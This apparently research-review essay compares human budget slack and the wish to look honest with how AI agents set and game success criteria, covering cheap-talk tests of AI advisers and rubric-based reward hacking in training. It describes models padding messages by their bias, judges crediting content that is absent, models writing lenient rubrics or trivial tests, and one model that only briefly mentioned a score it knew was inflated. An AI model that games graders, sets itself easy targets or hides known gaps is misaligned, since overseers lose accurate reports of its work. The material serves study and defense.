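Suppose the actual cost is 4,300 and possible costs range from 4,000 to 6,000. With a coarse system, the owner learns only that the cost is below 5,000, so the manager can report 4,900, take 600 in slack and still look honest. With a precise system, the owner learns that the cost is between 4,250 and 4,500. Looking honest now means giving up nearly all the slack, and some managers will decide that isn't worth it and take as much slack as they can.

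This result has not held up well. Abdel-Rahim and Stevens (2018), in *Information system precision and honesty in managerial reporting*, ran a computerised version of the experiment and found that precision increased honesty, though less so when the system was often wrong. They traced the earlier result to an unusual pattern across rounds in the group with the coarse system. Douthit, Majerczyk and McLuckie Thain (2024), in *Updated Theory and New Evidence on the Effect of Information System Precision*, replicated the original experiment and also found that slack fell as precision rose. A firm therefore has little reason to fear that better information about costs will reduce honesty. All three studies still support the broader claim that people respond to how honest they look.

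The best evidence that people claim less in order to look good comes from an experiment in which lying earned nothing. In *How Far Will Managers go to Look Like a Good Steward?* (Abdel-Rahim, Hales and Stevens, 2019), an investor entrusted money to a manager. The money grew tenfold, less a random production cost that only the manager saw, and the manager then took some pay and returned the rest. Managers returned more when an accurate report showed the investor how much pay they had taken than when the report gave only the total returned. A third group could label their pay as production cost. They relabelled some of it, and returned no more than managers whose report gave only the total.

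The relabelling earned the managers no extra money, since they had already chosen their pay. It only made them look less greedy. On average the managers didn't consider it dishonest, although the investors did. In a second experiment, managers could hide their pay without lying by choosing a report that gave only the total. About 70 percent instead chose the itemised report, which they could falsify, and most managers went on to falsify it.

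*Honest Lies* describes an experiment that comes closer to self-set targets. Participants predicted the outcomes of die rolls, reported the results themselves, and were paid under a proper scoring rule according to how well the two matched. The most profitable plan was to make a biased prediction and then report rolls that fitted it. Participants cheated when reporting the rolls, but few biased their predictions, apparently because an odd prediction would have made them look dishonest. About 95 percent gave up some money to appear honest, while only 44 percent showed a preference for honesty itself. Once participants had established an honest appearance, they cheated as much as they could.

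In a 2012 experiment by Church and colleagues, however, managers were no more honest when the assistant could see both the real cost and the report, and they said they cared little what the assistant thought. But the assistant was an anonymous student on the other side of a screen, and the researchers could see every cost sheet in all conditions, so no manager was unobserved.

Both motives seem to be real, and the wish to look honest is probably more common. This matters for acceptance criteria because readers can see a low threshold but often don't notice a missing requirement. A person concerned with appearances might avoid proposing "95 percent", but that concern gives them no reason to mention the duplicate customers if nobody else has thought of them.

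### What models say when they want a different outcome

Budget requests are a form of cheap talk, economists' term for messages that can be sent without penalty and that the listener can't verify. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models as advisers in the standard model of cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. The adviser sees a number ω between 0 and 1 and sends a message. The listener then picks a number and wants it as close as possible to ω. The adviser wants it close to ω + *b*, where *b* is the adviser's bias.

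If both sides play the game perfectly, the adviser can only name an interval that contains ω, because the listener would expect a precise figure to be inflated. With a bias of 0.12 there are at most two intervals, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1, and the listener responds with the midpoint, 0.13 or 0.63. An adviser who sees exactly 0.26 would like the listener to choose 0.38, which is equally far from both midpoints, so they have no reason to prefer either message. The adviser prefers to say "low" below 0.26 and "high" above it, so the listener can believe them. With a bias of only 0.01, the adviser can use seven intervals.

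The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3, and collected 39,569 messages. Every model played the game under several prompts. One was neutral, one told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one told it that accurate and honest communication was important. The researchers measured how much each message revealed about ω, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

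| Bias | Most that perfect players could reveal | What the models revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

These averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which too often answered in an unusable format. Switching between the honest and the payoff-maximising instructions had a negligible effect.

The models revealed so much because they typically sent ω plus their bias, *b*, as the message. For example, when ω was 0.50 and the bias was 0.12, the message was 0.62. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of the messages fell within 0.002 of ω + *b*. With no bias, the messages matched ω exactly.

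The messages are truthful in the sense that a listener who knows the bias can subtract it and recover ω. But a listener who takes 0.62 at face value will choose 0.62, which is the best choice for the adviser. In budgeting terms, the models padded every request by the full bias, and only the listener's ability to correct for the padding stopped them from getting it. The benchmark therefore gives no sign of the restraint that Evans and colleagues found in people. However, the models may have been recommending a choice rather than making a claim about ω. Most messages were bare numbers, so we can't tell which.

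The results also don't show that models passed up a chance to gain by being vague. The listener in the experiment was a statistical program that had learned how each model's messages related to ω. Against such a listener, an adviser with a bias of 0.12 who reveals everything loses 0.12², or about 0.014. An adviser who says only which of the two intervals ω falls in loses about 0.050, because the listener's guess is now also less accurate. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge this and say the results don't show what the models would do if vagueness benefited them.

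The newer models could have been vague. When the prompt told them how many intervals to use, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, stated a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of messages, depending on the model and the bias. The four older models almost never did. So an adviser's openness in this game may reflect its default behavior more than its ability.

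People responded much more strongly than the models to a statement about honesty. Honesty among the student managers rose from 0.25 to 0.62 when they heard that a colleague preferred an honest budget, while telling the models that honesty was important had almost no effect. The two experiments differ in almost every other respect, but the contrast is a reason not to rely on a prompt instruction to make an agent honest about its targets.

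Other tests give mixed results, sometimes for the same model. In Malenfant's experiment, Claude Fable 5 nearly always accepted a lower payoff to uncover a danger to its partner. In Epoch AI's test, the same model knew that its repeated runs had inflated its score but mentioned them only in passing. People who are generous with money can still be careless with the truth, and in a model too, one kind of good behaviour is weak evidence for another.

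### Can trained honesty do the work of conscience?

Conscience is useful to a firm because it leads some people to report costs honestly even when headquarters will never learn the real figures. The firm benefits from the trust contract only because such people exist. An AI model's honesty comes from training, and training can reward a true statement only if the grader (the person or program that scores the model's output) can tell that it is true. Where the grader can't tell, a model may learn to say whatever the grader accepts.

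Such a model would resemble the managers who relabelled their pay. If it is honest only because honesty satisfies its grader, it should be honest where graders could check the facts and less honest elsewhere. More training of the same kind probably wouldn't fix this, because it would only make the model better at satisfying the grader.

Trained honesty has some advantages over conscience. A firm can't tell how much a new employee minds lying, and in Hafalir and Menzies's model this makes some lying unavoidable. A developer can test the same AI model in thousands of situations and measure how often it misreports. Copies of an AI model also don't become less honest from watching their colleagues, unless the colleagues' reports are in the text they are working from. The experiments on peers suggest testing for this by showing an agent several padded lists of criteria from other agents and seeing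 whether its own criteria become more lenient.

A firm could test for conscience more directly by copying the trust contract. It would ask copies of an agent to forecast how well their tool will perform, tell some that someone will check the forecast and others that nobody ever will, and then check them all. Overconfidence would affect both groups equally, so it wouldn't explain a difference between their forecasts. A difference would mean that the agent's honesty depends on whether it expects to be checked. The weakness is that the agent might not believe that nobody will check, since developers do observe their models.

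Until such tests exist, it would be unwise to assume that an agent will show the restraint that firms can sometimes rely on from the people in the trust experiments. Trust works better than a strict hurdle when people leave more than half of the slack unclaimed, and nobody has measured how much AI agents leave unclaimed when they set their own targets.

### Asking for a fact

Asking for a factual statement is the easiest honesty control to use. Rankin and colleagues, and Douthit and Stevens, found that people often claim less slack when they must state what a project will cost than when they propose how to divide the money. An agent that drafts "at least 95 percent of rows must reach the database unchanged" is proposing a rule, not stating a fact, so it can be lenient without lying. The firm can instead ask what percentage the agent expects its tool to achieve.

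With people, this works at least partly through feelings. Plähn reports an experiment by Blay and colleagues (2019) in which having to state a fact made people more honest, especially those who experience negative emotions intensely. There is no good reason to assume an equivalent in an AI model, but developers do train models to make true statements and are much less likely to have trained them to propose demanding targets. Training may therefore have made models more reliable at answering factual questions than at proposing targets.

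The question helps even if the agent has no such habit. A truthful answer reveals any slack in the threshold, and if an agent regularly understates what it can do, its record will show forecasts below its results. A constant bias like the one the AI advisers showed is easy to correct once someone has measured it.

An agent that has just proposed a threshold of 95 percent may repeat that number as its forecast to stay consistent, so the user should ask for the forecast first, or ask a separate copy that has the same files but hasn't seen the proposed threshold. The user should also ask for the forecast and the proposed target as two separate figures. In the cheap-talk experiment, a single number could be read as either a fact or a recommendation, and that ambiguity can make slack hard to detect.

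A forecast is still only as accurate as the agent's knowledge of itself. An overconfident agent would answer a factual question wrongly even if it were honest.

To find missing requirements, the user needs facts about how the tool behaves. The question "Is this list complete?" is likely to get a yes. It is more useful to ask "What happens when the same customer appears in two files?", because the agent can look up the answer in its own code and the user can check it in a minute with two small files. But the user has to think of duplicates first. The user could instead ask which kinds of input the agent has not tested, which also calls for a factual answer but doesn't require knowing where the gap is. An agent that knows of a gap would then have to lie to hide it, whereas before it only had to leave it out.

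## What happens when a system is trained on criteria it wrote?

A system trained on criteria it wrote gets better at meeting them, whether or not they capture what anyone wanted. The criteria don't always become easier, and whether they do seems to depend mainly on how the training rewards the system for writing them.

An employee with an easy target may put in less effort for a quarter, and the firm can set a better target for the next one. Training is harder to reverse because it changes the model. Suppose an agent's list of success criteria for import tools has no rule for duplicate customers. If developers reward the agent for building tools that meet those criteria, it may keep neglecting duplicates when it works for firms that never saw the list.

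### How a rubric changes a model

Developers use rubrics to train models on work that has no answer key, such as giving medical advice. They start by attaching a rubric to each request. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early account of the method, recommends criteria that draw on expert knowledge, cover common errors as well as merits, carry weights, and make sense on their own.

The model then writes several answers to the same request, typically 8 or 16. A judge, usually another AI model, decides which criteria each answer meets. Let *w*ₖ be the weight of criterion *k*, and let *g*ₖ be 1 if the judge credits that criterion and 0 if not. When all the weights are positive,

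reward = (sum of *w*ₖ*g*ₖ) / (sum of *w*ₖ).

The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then adjusts the model to make answers like the above-average ones more likely and answers like the below-average ones less likely. After thousands of requests, the model tends to produce high-scoring answers even though it may never have seen a rubric.

### Mistaken judges and incomplete rubrics

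High scores can be misleading because the judge credits things that aren't there, or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, using rubrics from an existing collection. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the results but was not used in training.

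To measure the judge's errors, the researchers looked at the criteria it had newly credited since the previous check, 25 training steps earlier. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Subject | Weak judge, at first | Weak judge, by the end | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

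By the end of the medical training, most of the new progress the weak judge reported was false. The false share may be even higher, because the researchers counted an error only when the panel was unanimous. When the judges erred, they typically credited an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, read in a claim the answer never made, or accepted something only loosely related. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same.

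A better judge doesn't help with a gap in the rubric. The panel compared medical answers from the original model with answers from the model trained under the strong judge. Panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

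The rubrics had about 26 criteria per question. Criteria that required something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Only 8.6 percent was on criteria that required claims to be true or unwanted content to be absent. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the model with different rubric weights, so they can't be sure that the imbalance caused the decline, but the explanation is plausible because a model can earn more points for including things by writing more.

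### Making rubrics harder to exploit

One remedy keeps the rubric unchanged but ignores a random part of it at each training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) usually dropped 30 or 50 percent of the criteria. They scored all answers to the same request on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only some of the time.

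In the science experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, a stronger judge graded the model's answers on a separate benchmark. Under ordinary training, the model's benchmark score peaked at 67.5 percent and then fell by 21.5 points, even as the training judge's score kept rising. With half the criteria dropped, the benchmark score fell by 16.4 points, and its average over the last 200 steps was 57.4 percent instead of 50.4. That 7-point gain was the largest in the study, compared with a largest gain of 3 points in medicine.

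Dropout therefore slows the decline without preventing it. Stopping training when quality peaked would have preserved more of it, but developers need a way to detect the peak, and the stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal by having the model write answers with the rubric in view and measuring how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In every run, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

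A rubric may also be missing a criterion, which dropping others can't fix. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for missing criteria before training starts. An AI attacker writes an answer that gets full marks but has a defect. If a quality checker confirms the defect, a repairer revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer named Paris, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The repaired rubric also checked the location.

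Rubrics written directly by a model picked the better of two answers 70.11 percent of the time. The attacks and repairs raised this to 77.09 percent, compared with 73.97 percent for the best rival method. Accuracy reached only 72.80 percent when the system wrote sample answers without trying to exploit the rubric, so trying to exploit it helped. Models trained on the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

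For the import tool, an attacker would try to write a program that meets all three criteria but is still unfit for use, which is a good way to find the problem of duplicate customers. But the same model acts as attacker, checker and repairer, so if it misses duplicates in one role, it may miss them in the others.

Developers can also revise criteria during training, when they can see how the model exploits them. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) describe a patient who asked how often to have checkups after a stent operation. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only remarked that guidelines differ by region, but the judge gave it credit anyway. To see how common this was, the researchers deleted the content that a criterion required from 1,000 answers that had earned credit. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0 percent of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini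 in 69.8 percent.

Clearer wording can help, but revising a rubric to suit the model's answers risks moving it towards what the model already does. A manager who rewrites a department's goals after seeing its results runs the same risk. Fan and Yoon therefore keep the rubric's original meaning fixed. They accept a new wording only if it brings the judge closer to reference judgements on cases not used in the revision, and if a review finds that the requirement hasn't changed.

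The full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, by 6.00 to 20.40 percentage points over training with a fixed judge. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the revisions, because the method also changes the criteria's weights, requires evidence whenever credit is given, and adds a separate reward for answers that contain the relevant facts.

### How an easy rubric can win

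Now suppose the model also writes the rubric for the import tool, then makes four attempts at building it. All four attempts import files quickly and reject files that lack a required column. Attempt 1 also merges duplicate customers and recovers from interrupted imports. Attempt 2 adds only the merging, attempt 3 adds only the recovery, and attempt 4 adds neither. Rubric A lists all four requirements with equal weight, while Rubric B lists only speed and rejecting files that lack a required column.

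| Attempt | Score under Rubric A | Score under Rubric B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.75 | 1.00 |

If the developers use the average score as the rubric writer's reward, Rubric B gets a higher reward, and training makes rubrics like it more common. This can happen without anyone asking for leniency or the model aiming for an easy target. Even if the model first left out duplicates by accident, training reinforces the omission.

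The model also learns nothing about building the tool under Rubric B, because no attempt scores above the average. Under Rubric A, attempt 1 scores 0.25 above the average and attempt 4 scores 0.25 below it.

Rewarding the writer for rubrics that distinguish good work from bad fixes this. Suppose the firm's hidden tests pass only attempt 1. The writer receives a penalty whenever its rubric scores a successful attempt less than 0.2 above a failed one, and the penalty equals the shortfall. Rubric A scores attempt 1 at least 0.25 above the others, so it brings no penalty. Rubric B scores all the attempts equally, so its average penalty is 0.2.

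*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of penalty. Its agent splits a task into subtasks and gives each to a copy of itself, with success criteria that it fixes before the copy starts. The researchers chose not to reward the criteria through success on the task because the same model writes the criteria and does the work. They expected that the two could adapt to each other and raise scores without any real improvement. The reward for writing criteria depends on outcomes checked from outside, as in the training that made models' stated confidence more accurate.

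### Did the criteria become easier?

In one experiment, the criteria became easy even though the model that wrote them was separate from the model that had to meet them. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to write programs and another to write tests for them. A test counted as valid if it ran, didn't repeat another test and predicted the correct output. When the test writer was rewarded only for valid tests, it converged on trivial ones, and the program writer's rewards became inflated. The test writer got no reward when programs passed, so it had no incentive to help the program writer. Presumably it wrote trivial tests because the correct output is easier to predict for a simple input than for a difficult one.

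Results were best when half of the test writer's reward depended on exposing faults in the programs. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly warns that rewarding tests that all correct programs pass would also reward a test that accepts everything.

Wang and colleagues also argue that if one model wrote both programs and tests, and could see its own programs, it would write trivial tests that those programs would pass. They didn't train such a model. Their single-model comparison system hid the programs from the model when it wrote tests. With the smallest models, that system averaged 55.88 percent on coding benchmarks, against 56.95 percent for the two-model system.

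Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, trained one model on criteria it wrote. The model solved mathematics problems and wrote criteria for good reasoning, and a separate, fixed model judged whether the reasoning met them. The first model earned a reward for each criterion that some attempts met and others didn't, provided that meeting it correlated with getting the right answer. Under this reward, the criteria became harder to satisfy and more closely related to correct answers.

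Without that reward, the model met its own criteria more and more often, but the relation between meeting them and answering correctly didn't change. The criteria seem to have become more lenient, though the model may instead have got better at meeting criteria that were no easier than before. Scoring a fixed set of answers against criteria from early and late in training could show whether the criteria became easier.

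The criteria also improved in a system without an answer key. In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to answer requests and write rubrics. They rewarded a rubric when it helped a small judge model score the better of two answers higher. The share of criteria that were only a label, such as a single word, fell from 21.9 to 0.3 percent, while the share that named a specific expected value rose from 6.9 to 19.3 percent. The trained model averaged 69.3 percent on twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7 percent for one trained on rubrics written by GPT-4.1.

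Li and colleagues used no outside check to decide which answer was better. In one type of comparison, they assumed that the model's current answer was better than one from earlier in training. That is reasonable while the model is improving. But in the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, training made answers longer and less accurate. In a case like that, a model rewarded for writing rubrics that score later answers higher would learn to favour worse answers.

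Lyu and colleagues, who used outside checks, found that training the rubric writer raised success in a crafting game from 72.26 to 74.84 percent. In a set of text games where subtasks are harder to verify, success rose from 51.10 to 60.26 percent. When they also rewarded the writer for rubrics that spread scores widely, success in the crafting game fell to 65.77 percent, lower than without training the writer. A rubric can spread scores widely and still rank the answers in the wrong order. These results come from one small model in simulated games.

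Criteria can also become too easy without anyone changing them. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that when a rubric stopped distinguishing between a model's answers, it was almost always because every answer now met every criterion. *RARE* (2026) replaces such criteria during training with ones that check for the remaining differences between answers. Other failures have nothing to do with difficulty. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), the writer copied two existing criteria word for word as penalties, so an answer that met them gained and lost the same number of points.

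Several of these experiments trained a single model both to write criteria and to score well on them. But none rewarded the model for writing criteria just because they led to high scores, which is what happens in the example with Rubrics A and B. Their designers mostly saw the danger and avoided it. The argument that such a reward would lead to easier criteria therefore rests on the logic of the algorithm and on the trivial tests in *Code-A1*.

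### Ten reference items and a held-out check

Many firms have no hidden tests and no reliable metric for their agent's work. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that develops a metric and the agent's skills together. The metric combines small detectors, each for one kind of fault. The system tries many combinations and keeps revising them, much as the agent creates, revises and discards its own skills.

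A reference set of ten items keeps the metric tied to outside judgements. The search favours metrics that agree with this set and fit a consensus on a larger number of unlabelled outputs. But a metric can match ten items by luck. If each item is labelled good or bad, a metric that assigns labels at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. A search through 1,000 such metrics would have about a 62 percent chance of finding at least one that does. The researchers therefore audit the metric against items kept out of the search.

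The researchers tested the system on programming, database queries and report writing. The agent improved 88 to 110 percent as much as it did when guided by correct answers or the best available rubric. For example, if correct answers would have raised an agent's success rate from 50 to 60 percent, the system would have raised it to between 58.8 and 61 percent. When they removed the safeguards based on the reference items, the metric no longer detected anything useful.

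The agent's skills came to exploit the rubric for reports despite the safeguards. A separate judge detected this, and adding one detector fixed the problem. Another judge then preferred the new reports to the originals in 77 percent of the pairs where it had a preference. So ten items kept the metric from becoming empty but didn't cover every way of gaming it. A firm could probably write ten such items for its import tool in an afternoon, and one of them should be a customer who appears in two files.

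### Managers who mistake the measure for the goal

The nearest human equivalent is surrogation, in which managers come to treat a measure as the goal it stands for. A manager whose job is to make customers happier may start to believe that the satisfaction survey *is* customer satisfaction. Harris and Tayler (2019) describe how Wells Fargo, an American bank, let its measure of cross-selling (selling more products to existing customers) displace its strategy of building long-term relationships. This led to a scandal over fraudulent accounts.

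Surrogation differs from the gaming that Jensen describes because the manager isn't just chasing a bonus. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) found that bonuses made surrogation worse, but that it continued without them, and even when maximising the measure cost managers money. Black and colleagues (2021) found that showing managers a measure can be enough to cause it. By contrast, a model trained on a rubric may never see the rubric, and a score affects the model only if the training algorithm uses it.

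Surrogation is a confusion about what the measure means, but a trained model needn't be confused. It may be able to explain that a good medical answer is short and accurate, and still write a long one with mistakes because such answers earned higher rewards.

Some remedies for surrogation also work less well for models. Basing pay on several measures reduces surrogation in managers, but the medical model's answers got worse under rubrics with about 26 criteria each. In a later study, Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers who helped select a strategy were less prone to surrogation. Writing its own rubric may not help a model in the same way, because the model is choosing the measure, whereas those managers helped choose the goal.

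Managers can overcome surrogation with some effort, so reminding them what the survey was for may be enough. Stating the real goal in a prompt may likewise improve a model's answer, but it doesn't change the model, and every other copy will still have the habits learned from the rubric.
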